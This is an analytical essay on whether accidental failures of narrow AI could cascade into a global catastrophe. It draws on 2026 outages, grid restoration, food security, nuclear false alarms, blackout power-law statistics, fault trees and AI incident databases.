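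Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports preliminary findings that capacity fell by 14% and that the defect came from an update in July. With 14% less capacity, each remaining server has to carry about 16% more traffic, not counting any from Teams. More than 80% of the affected servers eventually stopped responding. The outage combined a common cause with a cascade, since all the servers had the same defect and each failure added to the load on the rest.

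On 16 November, customers of several large banks reported banking problems, but these centred on Chase and on customers of other banks who were trying to exchange money with it (Bussewitz and Sweet, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, 2026). The payment network Zelle was fully operational, though some of its payments were late because a bank at one end was slow. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in hardware systems on its own premises (Semblen, *Online outages reported at major US banks*, 2026).

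The NSA said its internal network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Clayton linked the maintenance to PHP, a widely used programming language.

The Washington Sun gave a different explanation, reporting that bank executives and NSA officials had privately told Congress about a rush to patch software flaws that AI had discovered. According to Tangermann's summary of the report in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), a congressional official said that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems were designed for. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated the story's central claim misleading. It found that the story relied on three anonymous sources and conflicted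 with explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA.

A weaker version of the claim has better evidence. Clayton said publicly that AI had made vulnerabilities easier to find, that organisations including the NSA were patching the systems where they had found them, and that outages can happen when staff take systems down and restart them. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that AI was creating pressure to patch many systems immediately and often all at once. Both were describing a general trend, so their statements do not establish the cause of any particular outage.

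| Outage | Explanation given | Could a patch for an AI-discovered flaw be involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | A defect from July, exposed by heavy load | Only if the July update was such a patch |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Possible, but the bank's explanation does not suggest it |
| Apple, 17 November | Only the general official statement | Unknown |
| NSA, 17 November | Scheduled maintenance related to PHP | Plausible |

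The NSA outage is the most plausible case of a link to AI. Segal (2026), in *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, notes that researchers had used AI tools in the preceding weeks to find major bugs in PHP. But the outage would be linked to that work only if the NSA was fixing those bugs and the fix, rather than some other part of the maintenance, brought the network down. The description of the maintenance as "scheduled routine" also doesn't suggest a rush. Segal concludes that the public evidence points to unconnected events with different technical causes.

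Outages with separate technical causes can still share an underlying influence. Suppose 1,000 organisations each install 10 patches a month, and one patch in 500 causes an outage. Together they will have about 20 outages a month. If AI finds so many flaws that each organisation has to install 40 patches a month, and hurried testing doubles the failure rate, they will have about 160. Each outage would have its own faulty patch, so investigators who examined them one at a time would correctly report no technical link between them. To detect AI's influence, they would have to compare the number of outages after security patches with the number in earlier years, using more than a single bad week of data.

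If this happens, AI could indirectly lead to failures in infrastructure that runs on ordinary software, even though the models that find the flaws work as intended. This would not count as an accident with narrow AI in the sense used so far, and more reliable models might make the problem worse by finding more flaws.

Ignoring the flaws would also be unsafe, since attackers can use similar models to find them. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) quotes a letter to Clayton in which two senators warned that testing and installing patches across interconnected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. Patching faster gives attackers less time but makes it more likely that a patch will cause an outage.

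## Could a cascade of this kind become a global catastrophe?

A power failure would have to last for months across much of the world to become a global catastrophe, but grids whose equipment survived have restarted within days. A false warning of nuclear attack is more worrying, because a small fault could lead to enormous harm without spreading through any infrastructure.

In their "pathway-and-barrier approach", Sienicki and Sienicki examine what could carry the harm forward and what could block each step towards disaster. For a blackout, the path has five premises, and the last matters only for an existential catastrophe.

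| Premise | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The failure crosses borders between grids, countries and technologies | Strong for software faults, weak for blackouts |
| Restoration fails for months | Known only after physical destruction of equipment |
| The outage outlasts stocks of fuel, food and medicine | Likely if the outage is long; food is the best-studied part |
| At least 10 million people die | Plausible if the first three premises hold worldwide |
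| Recovery never comes | Conjecture |

### Crossing borders

Blackouts and faulty programs cross borders in different ways. Swings in voltage or frequency spread through alternating-current lines, and the world has many separate alternating-current grids. Britain and continental Europe have separate grids, as do the eastern United States, the western United States and Texas. The links between these grids mostly carry direct current, which does not pass on such swings. Even within one grid, protective equipment can disconnect a failing region, as it did at the French border during the Iberian blackout of 2025.

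A faulty program can bypass all of these barriers. CrowdStrike's update reached computers around the world in 78 minutes, and a flaw in a widely used grid model could spread just as fast. But the flaw would then have to cause blackouts in grids with different power stations, reserves and rules, some of them at noon and others at midnight. This variety makes a simultaneous collapse much harder to cause, though it would offer less protection if operators everywhere came to depend on the same model.

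Failures spread more easily from one technology to another, as when trains and phones failed in the Iberian blackout. Those services came back with the power, though, so the harm added by losing them depends mostly on how long the grid takes to restart.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need outside electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls, so operators cannot simply switch a dead grid back on. They begin with the few stations that can start without it. The *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a draft plan from Britain's grid operator, NESO, describes how each of these stations energises the lines around it to form a "power island". Engineers then reconnect customers in blocks, about ten minutes apart, checking that the island stays stable. Other stations use the island's power to start up, and as the islands grow, operators join them.

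The British government requires the country to be able, by 31 December 2026, to restore 60% of electricity demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days. Britain has never had to restore its whole grid. After Spain's blackout, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported a faster recovery than the British standard requires, with 99.95% of demand back by 7 a.m. the next day, less than 19 hours after the collapse. But Spain could draw on a neighbouring grid that was still running, which would not be possible in a worldwide blackout.

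Communications are a weak point because even restarting the grid depends on them, as Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) note in *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe. NESO warns that mobile phones and landlines may work only briefly after a national power cut, and asked the companies involved how they would manage without them. Fuel and batteries at power stations also run down. NESO has confirmation that 83% of the generating capacity it has under contract for a restart can withstand 72 hours without outside power. If the first attempts failed and the restart lasted past the third day, operators could begin to lose stations they were counting on.

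The obvious defence against faulty software is to run the grid by hand. Jehn and colleagues note that Ukrainian operators did this after Russian attacks disabled digital equipment, but that more modern grids are generally less able to. AI could therefore weaken the defence that would matter most in an AI failure, if utilities stop keeping the switches and staff that manual control needs. NESO is developing software to support restart decisions. Such tools should speed up recovery if they do not share the fault that caused the blackout.

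Restoring power takes months when equipment is destroyed. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) describes an island, apparently Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, that had recovered less than 20% of its electricity after a month. The last customers in Puerto Rico waited about 11 months for power. Large transformers are especially slow to replace because manufacturers often build them to order, which takes one to two years.

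An AI accident would have to cause damage on that scale to keep a grid down for months. A controller could conceivably overload transformers, but protective relays normally disconnect them first. In August 2003, relays spread the blackout by disconnecting lines and power stations, but they also saved most of that equipment, so power could return within days. A software fault that both misdirected the grid and disabled its protection would be much more dangerous, but none of the accidents so far has involved such a fault.

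### Feeding people without industry

In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016), Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues examined a world where industry and electrical machines stop working indefinitely. They assumed that farm yields would fall to preindustrial levels, about 60% below today's.

In theory, there would still be enough food, because people now waste so much of it. About 35% of food is lost after harvest. Cole and colleagues assumed that desperate people would halve this loss and divert almost no edible crops to livestock, pets or biofuel. The harvest would then meet 115% of human food needs, a surplus that a further 13% drop in the harvest would eliminate. Clearing forests for farmland could raise the harvest to 380% of needs, but would do terrible harm to wildlife.

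The worldwide average also conceals large differences between continents. The table shows their estimates of the food available before anyone moves.

| Continent | Food per person per day | Stored food | People who would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 5,500 kcal | 9.7 months | 400 million arrive |
| South America | 3,300 kcal | 5.0 months | None |
| Europe | 1,300 kcal | 6.9 months | 280 million leave |
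| Asia | 2,200 kcal | 3.4 months | None |
| Oceania | 7,400 kcal | 13.2 months | 40 million arrive |
| Africa | 1,800 kcal | 1.7 months | 160 million leave |

In this plan, 440 million people cross oceans, many of them in wind-powered ships, before their stored food runs out. Cole and colleagues think that other foods, such as fish and calories from crop residues, would probably make this migration unnecessary. They also say that they consider only what is technically possible and leave out economics and politics. Their result is good evidence that losing industry would not necessarily starve everyone, but it is weak evidence about how many people would get enough food.

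*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) replaces the preindustrial assumption with a statistical model. The model relates current yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans around the world to the fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery used in each place, and then estimates yields without those inputs. In the first year, farmers would still have some stocks. The world's diesel stocks, for example, would run farm machinery for about a year if other users went without. Yields that year would fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks were gone, yields would be 35–48% below today's, with losses of up to 75% in places such as central Europe.

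This is less severe than a 60% drop. If every crop lost 48%, the remaining food would cover about 150% of human needs by Cole and colleagues' accounting, instead of 115%. But Moersdorf and colleagues think their own figures are probably too optimistic, because they lacked data on seeds, crop varieties and farmers' knowledge. A more serious limitation is that their method relies on places that farm without machines today, which have suitable tools, draft animals and people who know the work. An Iowa farmer whose tractor stopped last month has none of these, so the method may be better at estimating the yields farming could settle at after some years than those of the second harvest.

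The time available is short in any case. Moersdorf and colleagues cite estimates that world food reserves last four to seven months, and warn that frightened governments could ban exports and cause hunger while there was still enough food. Neither study covers medicine or clean water, which many people would run out of long before grain, and someone on dialysis, for example, needs treatment within days.

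The scenario is also far worse than most software failures could produce. Moersdorf and colleagues and Jehn and colleagues list the same four possible causes of a global loss of infrastructure: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks and an extreme pandemic. Neither group lists an accidental AI failure, and a faulty forecast would leave tractors, fertiliser plants and transformers in working order. The studies therefore support the claim that a long outage would be catastrophic, but they are not evidence that an AI accident would cause one. Jehn and colleagues also expect farms that use few industrial inputs, including many smallholdings, to keep producing roughly what they do now.

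### Deaths and social collapse

Puerto Rico gives a rough idea of how deadly a long outage can be. The island's government accepted an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths in the six months after the hurricane, in a population of about 3.3 million. The same death rate worldwide would mean about 7.5 million deaths, close to the 10 million that would clearly count as a global catastrophe in Bostrom and Ćirković's book. This figure could be too high, because the storm itself caused some of the deaths, or too low, because Puerto Rico received fuel, food and engineers from the mainland, while a world without power would have no outside help. Jehn and colleagues use a stricter definition, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which would be more than 100 times as many deaths.

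To reach that level, the outage would probably have to destroy social order as well. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), a draft chapter for the same book, the economist Robin Hanson explained why a society can lose much more than the first shock destroys. Production depends on many specialised systems at once, so a long failure of one can stop the others. Cooperation also depends on people expecting to need each other's goodwill later. Hanson imagines a judge who would normally never take a bribe but accepts one when his life is at stake. Other people then expect thieves to go unpunished and stop investing in anything that could be stolen.

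This kind of amplification has some historical support. According to Jehn and colleagues, destroying around 30% of Japan's industrial capacity in the Second World War cut its production by around 80%. But Japan was also under blockade, and it rebuilt within a generation.

Hanson also tried to work out which disasters deserve the most concern. For many kinds, the chance that an event exceeds a severity s roughly follows a power law:

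P(severity > s) = k × s^(−α)

Here k sets how common the disasters are, and α sets how quickly larger ones become rarer. For deaths in floods, Hanson gives an α of 1.35, so a flood that kills at least ten times as many people is about 22 times rarer. For wars and earthquakes α is 0.41, so one that kills at least ten times as many people is only about 2.6 times rarer. When α is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the few largest events. Hanson gives no α for blackouts or software failures, so his argument doesn't show whether they behave more like floods or more like wars.

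Extending these curves to events nobody has observed is also risky. If everyone were about equally vulnerable, Hanson's curve for wars would imply a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000 that a war would kill everyone. If people differ greatly in their ability to survive, the yearly chance that a war would leave fewer than 100 people alive is about 1 in 500,000. Both estimates are based on the same data, and the difference comes from the assumption about how much people's ability to survive varies. Hanson called the analysis "very crude".

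Even a collapse that killed most people would not have to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two questions with a simple formula:

P(existential outcome through catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Q is the chance that, after the catastrophe, humanity still avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of control over its future. A failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible, so an argument for a low Q has to identify something that would keep blocking every route to recovery.

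The loss of electricity has no obvious mechanism of this kind. People lived without it for most of history, and survivors would have books, scrap metal and better crops than their ancestors had. Hanson assumed that as few as 100 people living close together could be enough for humanity to recover, because groups of about 70 seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. He estimated that their descendants would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, an essay on an online forum, judges extinction "fairly unlikely" even after a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people and leaves about 800,000. These are educated guesses, but the claim that a blackout would permanently end civilisation has even less support.

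### A cascade during another disaster

An AI failure might do much more harm if society were already using its engineers, money and spare parts on something else. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk is a slow version of this idea, and two simultaneous emergencies would be a faster one.

*Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) models a heatwave and a cyberattack on the power network in New York State. Neither affected other parts of the economy when it happened alone, but together they caused losses of $2 million to $120 million, or 2.7% of the state's daily output in the worst case. These are lower limits, but even the highest figure is about 80,000 times too small for a $10 trillion catastrophe. The model does show that two shocks can do harm together when a system could absorb either one alone. A heatwave that coincided with an accidental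 failure of the same equipment would presumably have a similar effect.

Short emergencies rarely coincide. Suppose a country has one serious AI cascade and one natural disaster every ten years on average, each lasting a week. If they are unrelated, they will overlap about once in 2,600 years. If the other crisis is instead a pandemic or war that lasts two years, they will overlap about once in 50 years. Long crises are therefore the greater concern, even if they are less intense.

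The disaster may also trigger the AI failure, in which case the two need not coincide by chance. For example, a record heatwave raises demand for electricity, strains power lines and takes a forecasting model outside its training data, all in the same week.

However, different emergencies often use up different resources. COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in 2020, but grids kept running because most line engineers and control-room staff could still work. Moersdorf and colleagues think that a far deadlier pandemic might frighten these workers into staying at home, and the grid could then fail without any AI failure. War is harder on infrastructure, but Ukraine has repeatedly repaired its grid under bombardment, though its people have endured long power cuts.

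*Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017) considers how people could eat if they lost both industry and most sunlight, for instance after a nuclear war. It proposes extracting food from leaves, growing mushrooms on dead trees, fishing, and planting hardy crops in the tropics, and concludes that these methods could feed everyone "given minimal preparation". If that is right, people could survive even this double disaster, but they would need to know about the methods before communications failed.

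In all of these combinations, the war, pandemic or loss of sunlight does most of the damage, and the AI failure makes it worse. There is good evidence that disasters can compound each other, but it is conjecture that an AI failure could add enough harm to cause a global catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

A false warning could do the most harm by starting a nuclear war, which could kill far more than 10 million people even if the original fault was brief and left the power grid working. The main safeguard is the judgement of a few people, who may have only minutes to decide. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take half that or less. Leaders who fear losing their own missiles on the ground have a reason to launch before any explosion confirms an attack.

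On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live missile warning system, and screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

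On 3 June 1980 the screens showed incoming missiles again, but the number kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines before officers decided that the warning was false. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced both alarms to a 46-cent computer chip in a device that sent warning messages to the command posts. To test the connection, the device constantly transmitted messages reporting zero missiles, and the faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The military fixed the problem cheaply by adding error checks and changing the test message so that it no longer looked like a report of an attack.

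The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when relations with the United States were very tense. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later admitted that he had never been completely sure. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

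These narrow technical faults passed through several layers of a military organisation within minutes. People stopped them each time, partly by checking a separate source of information. How close the faults came to causing a war is disputed. Petrov's superiors would have had other evidence to consider if he had reported an attack, and American officers were used to dismissing errors. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 conferences to evaluate possible missile threats, about two a week, and every threat turned out to be false. That record can support either side of the dispute, because the checks worked every time but a single failure could have led to war.

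### AI in early warning

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a US law passed the following month made human control national policy. Russia joined neither the 2022 commitment nor the 2024 agreement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

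These promises mostly concern the decision to launch, but the accidents of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all began earlier, with the information people received. A president who makes the final decision alone still relies on whatever classified a flash as a missile. The debate of 2025 and 2026 is therefore largely about how much AI to allow in early warning and in the advice leaders receive. Supporters point out that AI could combine data from many sensors faster than people can, which might catch more errors and give leaders more time to think. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that AI may improve detection and analysis, but cite research from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace institute, on how it might also shorten the time for checking and political judgement.

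Nobody has records of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train a detection model partly on simulations. The model might then misread, with high confidence, something the simulations left out, as the Soviet satellite system misread sunlit clouds. Separate sensors are the main protection against such errors, but they would protect less if the models that interpret satellite and radar data were trained on the same simulated attacks.

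An AI warning system that produces fewer false alarms could still make war more likely if officers trust it more. Suppose the existing system produces ten false alarms a year, and officers, used to them, mistake one in a million for a real attack. A fatal mistake then happens once in 100,000 years on average. Now suppose AI reduces false alarms to one every ten years, but officers trust the new system enough to believe one false alarm in 1,000. A fatal mistake now happens once in 10,000 years on average, ten times as often, despite there being 100 times fewer false alarms. These figures are invented. Good training could keep officers sceptical, but testing the software alone would not reveal the problem.

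A cascade in civilian infrastructure could also be mistaken for an attack. This happened on a small scale during the blackout of 9 November 1965 in the north-eastern United States. The government had installed sensors near cities to detect nuclear explosions. Their displays were supposed to turn yellow if a sensor lost power, but because of wiring errors, two displays turned red, the signal for an explosion. A civil emergency command centre went on full alert, though the armed forces apparently did not.

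The United States has since suggested that it might respond with nuclear weapons to some non-nuclear attacks, including, according to its 2018 policy review, attacks on civilian infrastructure. Suspicions of an attack did little harm during the American outages of November 2026, because the country was not in a confrontation with another nuclear power. During such a confrontation, leaders might have to decide before engineers had found the cause of a blackout whether it was an accident or the first move in a war.

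## How likely is it, and can the probability be estimated?

Nobody can yet give a reliable probability that accidents with narrow AI will cause a global catastrophe. Records are good enough to estimate how often large regional blackouts happen, but using that rate to estimate the chance of a worldwide disaster would require numbers that nobody has measured.

### The sizes of blackouts

Hanson gave no power-law exponent for blackouts, but engineers have measured several. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) analysed blackouts reported to NERC from 1984 to 2006. They measured blackout size, s, in megawatts of lost load, and fitted a curve in which the chance of a blackout larger than s falls as 1/s^α. Fitting by eye gave an α of 0.94 for the Eastern grid and 1.02 for the Western one. A more objective method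 gave 0.82 and 0.98, although the Eastern fit was poor.

Distributions like this are called heavy-tailed because very large events are much more common than people tend to expect. With an α of 1, a blackout above 30,000 megawatts is only 30 times rarer than one above 1,000, and the Western record includes one of 30,390 megawatts. If every extra 1,000 megawatts instead halved the chance of a blackout, one above 30,000 would be about 500 million times rarer than one above 1,000.

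An α of 1 also means that an event ten times larger is ten times rarer. The table compares this rule with the Western record, which Carreras and colleagues scaled to 1,000 blackouts, about 200 years' worth.

| Load lost | Blackouts above this size, per 1,000 | What the 1/s rule predicts from the 1,000 MW count |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 441 | 486 |
| 1,000 MW | 243 | 243 |
| 5,000 MW | 45 | 49 |
| 10,000 MW | 18 | 24 |

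The rule works fairly well, though it predicts too many of the largest blackouts. Eighteen blackouts in 200 years is about one every 11 years, so by the same rule the West should lose more than 100,000 megawatts about once every 110 years.

Hines, Apt and Talukdar made a similar extrapolation for the whole continent in *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009). They found an α of 1.2 and calculated that the "100-year blackout" would cut off 186,000 megawatts. That is about a quarter of US peak demand in 2000, and three times the size of the August 2003 blackout. But their α is uncertain by about 0.1 either way. The same method gives about 125,000 megawatts if α is 1.3 and about 300,000 if it is 1.1.

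*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists studies that also found heavy tails in New Zealand, China and Norway, among other places. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) reports them in the cost of local outages at five US utilities, with α between 0.73 and 1.47. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) measures customer minutes without power instead and reports almost the same range. The utility with the highest α, and so the lightest tail, was the most urban.

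These exponents make it hard to multiply the probability of a blackout by its average harm. If α is 1 or less and blackout sizes have no upper limit, the average size is infinite. Real sizes do have a limit, but the average still varies widely from one period to the next. The long-run average for the Western grid is about 1,500 megawatts, and Carreras and colleagues calculated that the average of a single year's blackouts would come within 500 megawatts of this only 15% of the time. A ten-year average would do so slightly more than half the time.

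### Where the curve stops

The whole Western grid carries about 150,000 megawatts, yet the 1/s rule predicts a Western blackout of more than 1,000,000 megawatts every 1,100 years. The actual curve must therefore fall to zero by about 150,000 megawatts. Nobody knows how it falls, because no recorded blackout took down all or nearly all of a North American grid. In branching models, how it falls depends on the propagation rate.

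This unknown part of the curve has a large effect on the estimated risk. Carreras and colleagues multiplied probability by cost and found that Western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried roughly 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000. When they added one imaginary blackout of the entire grid to the 111 real ones in their data, the risk from large blackouts rose almost fivefold.

AI's effect on the tail may depend on why the tail is heavy. Carreras and colleagues favour the explanation that utilities run grids close to their limits and strengthen them after each failure. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, thought the times between blackouts were evidence against this, but Carreras and colleagues reply that those times reflect only what triggers blackouts. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead argues that blackout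 sizes follow city sizes, which are also heavy-tailed. AI may hardly change α if city sizes are the cause, but if the cause is that grids run close to their limits, software that lets utilities use up their spare capacity could make the tail heavier.

A global catastrophe would need many separate grids to fail together, and the curve for one grid contains no information about how likely that is. The curve also measures the size of blackouts, whereas the harm would depend mostly on their duration. Hines and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and duration, and the frequency of long blackouts fell faster than a power law would predict. Carreras and colleagues, using the same source of data, assumed that duration grows with the square root of size. Ahmad and Dobson chose a total blackout lasting one month as a rough upper limit for a single utility, which is shorter than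 the outages that could plausibly kill 10 million people.

### Fault trees and shared causes

Engineers often use a fault tree to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. They start with the accident and work backwards to the failures that could produce it. They multiply the probabilities when several failures must all occur, and add them when any one of several routes is enough. Adding is accurate when the probabilities are small.

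Suppose a city's electricity demand forecast is badly wrong once a year. When it is, the reserve power stations fail to start one time in 100, and the operators fail to cut demand quickly enough one time in 50. The city blacks out if all three things go wrong. It also blacks out if a storm brings down the main power line while the second line is out for repair. A storm brings down the main line once in ten years, and the chance that the second line is out at the time is one in 1,000. Overall, the city blacks out about once in 3,300 years.

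The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose a record heatwave comes once in 20 years and always makes the forecasting model fail. One time in five, the heat also stops the reserve stations from starting. The operators rely on a second program trained on the same mild summers as the forecasting model, so they react too late one time in four.

| Route to a blackout | Calculation | Average interval |
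|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast error | 1 × 1/100 × 1/50 | 5,000 years |
| Storm | 1/10 × 1/1,000 | 10,000 years |
| Record heatwave | 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/4 | 400 years |
| All three routes | Sum of the above | About 360 years |

The heatwave makes a blackout about nine times as likely, even though every part is as reliable on an ordinary day as it was before. The beta-factor formula makes a similar correction for identical backups, but here the forecast, the power station and the control-room crew share only the weather.

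A fault tree for a global catastrophe would have to multiply at least four probabilities, one for each step from the first AI failure to worldwide harm. Suppose each estimate could be ten times too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the product is typically uncertain by a factor of about 100 in each direction. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year would then have a range of about 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. If all four estimates are too high, or all four are too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

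### Combining scenarios with underwriting

A fault tree also includes only the routes that somebody has thought of. An analyst who forgot the heatwave would have confidently reported 3,300 years. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reduce this problem for the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet, and want institutions to move events steadily from the third group to the second.

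In each round, an agency writes a detailed scenario of one catastrophe, and insurance underwriters estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result and starts on another scenario. The process is modelled on a US terrorism-insurance programme, which sends insurers a precise description of an imaginary attack and asks what they would have to pay.

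The same procedure could cover the water controller that idles the pumps in 401 towns. Suppose underwriters estimate that this would happen once in 500 years and cost $5 billion, an average loss of $10 million a year. In the paper's model, an analyst who does no organised speculation has only some chance of including such an event. If that chance is 20%, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by $8 million on average.

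Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, so that a frightening story does not automatically get a high probability. This safeguard is sensible, but it fails if the story also frightens the underwriters. The calculated benefit also depends on the underwriters' errors averaging out to zero, which nobody could check for events that have never happened.

The method suits cascades less well than single disasters. Its basic model assumes that catastrophes occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real catastrophes can be correlated, as when damage to power grids and transport spreads to financial markets, and they expect a modified model could account for this. The model also uses average losses, and blackout records show that these are very hard to estimate when the distribution of losses has a heavy tail. The paper offers a procedure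 but does not estimate the probability of any kind of AI catastrophe.

### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers already publish scenarios for losses across the world economy. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system and put the global loss at $3.5 trillion over five years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* reports that this figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. An average that low means the worst version has at most about 9% of the weight.

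Losses in the worst version of Lloyd's payments-system scenario would exceed $10 trillion, which clearly counts as a global catastrophe in Bostrom and Ćirković's book. The scenario is therefore some evidence that losing a payments system could do that much economic damage. But it begins with a deliberate attack, and the losses assume that the attack succeeds. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023), Lloyd's gave a one-in-30-year figure for a "major" event, in which key computer systems fail. That figure cannot be used as the probability of an AI accident, because attackers choose their targets.

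Lloyd's has also modelled a solar storm, a disaster with no attacker. InsurTech Insights' *Lloyd's Highlights Extreme Space Weather Risks* reports a loss of $2.4 trillion over five years, or $1.2 trillion in the mildest scenario. The lack of an attacker makes a storm closer to an accident, but unlike most software faults, it can destroy equipment.

### Expert forecasts

Researchers could also ask experts to estimate the probability, but the question has to be about this specific risk. The survey by Saeri and colleagues did not isolate accidental infrastructure failures. A forecast of AI catastrophe in general would not isolate them either, and it could mostly reflect worries about superintelligence or engineered diseases.

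A usable question would specify the system, the harm and the date. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2030, a power cut will last more than a week for at least 10 million people and an official investigation will name an error by an AI forecasting or control system as a cause. They could also estimate how likely such an outage would be if no AI were involved, which would show how much of the risk they attribute to AI. The estimates would still be about a regional disaster, but the outcome would eventually show how accurate the forecasters were.

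### What incident databases count and miss

Records of smaller AI failures might provide better numbers for a fault tree. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known public collections. The AI Incident Database, which relies on reports from volunteers, held 1,460 incidents. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

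The totals differ partly because the collections count incidents differently. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort news coverage in four-day windows, so an accident that stays in the news can appear several times. Human editors at the AI Incident Database combine reports of the same event.

An accident has to pass six filters to appear in either collection. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The people who maintain the collection must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the accidents that reached each filter passed it, one in 64 would be included.

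The second filter probably matters most for infrastructure. A large blackout will make the news, but reporters may never learn that a trained model produced the forecast behind it. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) argues that voluntary, general-purpose databases lead to underreporting of incidents in critical infrastructure. Media coverage also favours large companies in English-speaking countries, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' financial disclosures. The companies it links to the most incidents include Alphabet, OpenAI and TikTok, whose products millions of people use directly, whereas few people know which company supplies their waterworks' software.

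Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether the systems were becoming more dangerous, because it would also rise as more people used them. Mengesha and colleagues estimate, for example, that US conversations in which a chatbot responded badly to a user at risk of self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations with such users tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. A similar calculation for power grids would require the number of automated decisions that utilities make with AI. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on use either do not exist or are not public.

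Near misses are especially valuable where disasters are rare. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) cites aviation, where official databases record near misses because they expose weaknesses before anyone is hurt. In the invented city, 4,999 of every 5,000 ordinary forecast errors end without a blackout. One city would need centuries to check whether its reserve stations fail to start only one time in 100. If 60 similar cities pooled ten years of records, they would have 600 forecast errors and could expect about six failed starts, enough for a rough check.

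Both databases accept near misses, but an error that a dispatcher corrects rarely makes the news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, while developers and operators can collect full data on their own systems. Utilities and their suppliers may therefore already hold the most useful records.

### A clean record and a growing exposure

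No accident with narrow AI has caused a global catastrophe. This is evidence about the risk, but it rules out only high frequencies. If such catastrophes happened three times a decade on average, there would still be a 5% chance of a decade without one. At an average of once a century, that chance would be about 90%, and at once in 10,000 years it would be 99.9%, so a decade without a catastrophe does little to distinguish between those two rates.

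Past failures may also be a poor guide to future ones, because the systems are changing. Mengesha and colleagues note the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure. The sudden disconnections of data centres in Virginia have also become larger. Better technology does not necessarily make large failures rarer. Hines and colleagues expected two decades of improvements in computing and control to have reduced the number of large blackouts between 1984 and 2006, but they found no decrease.

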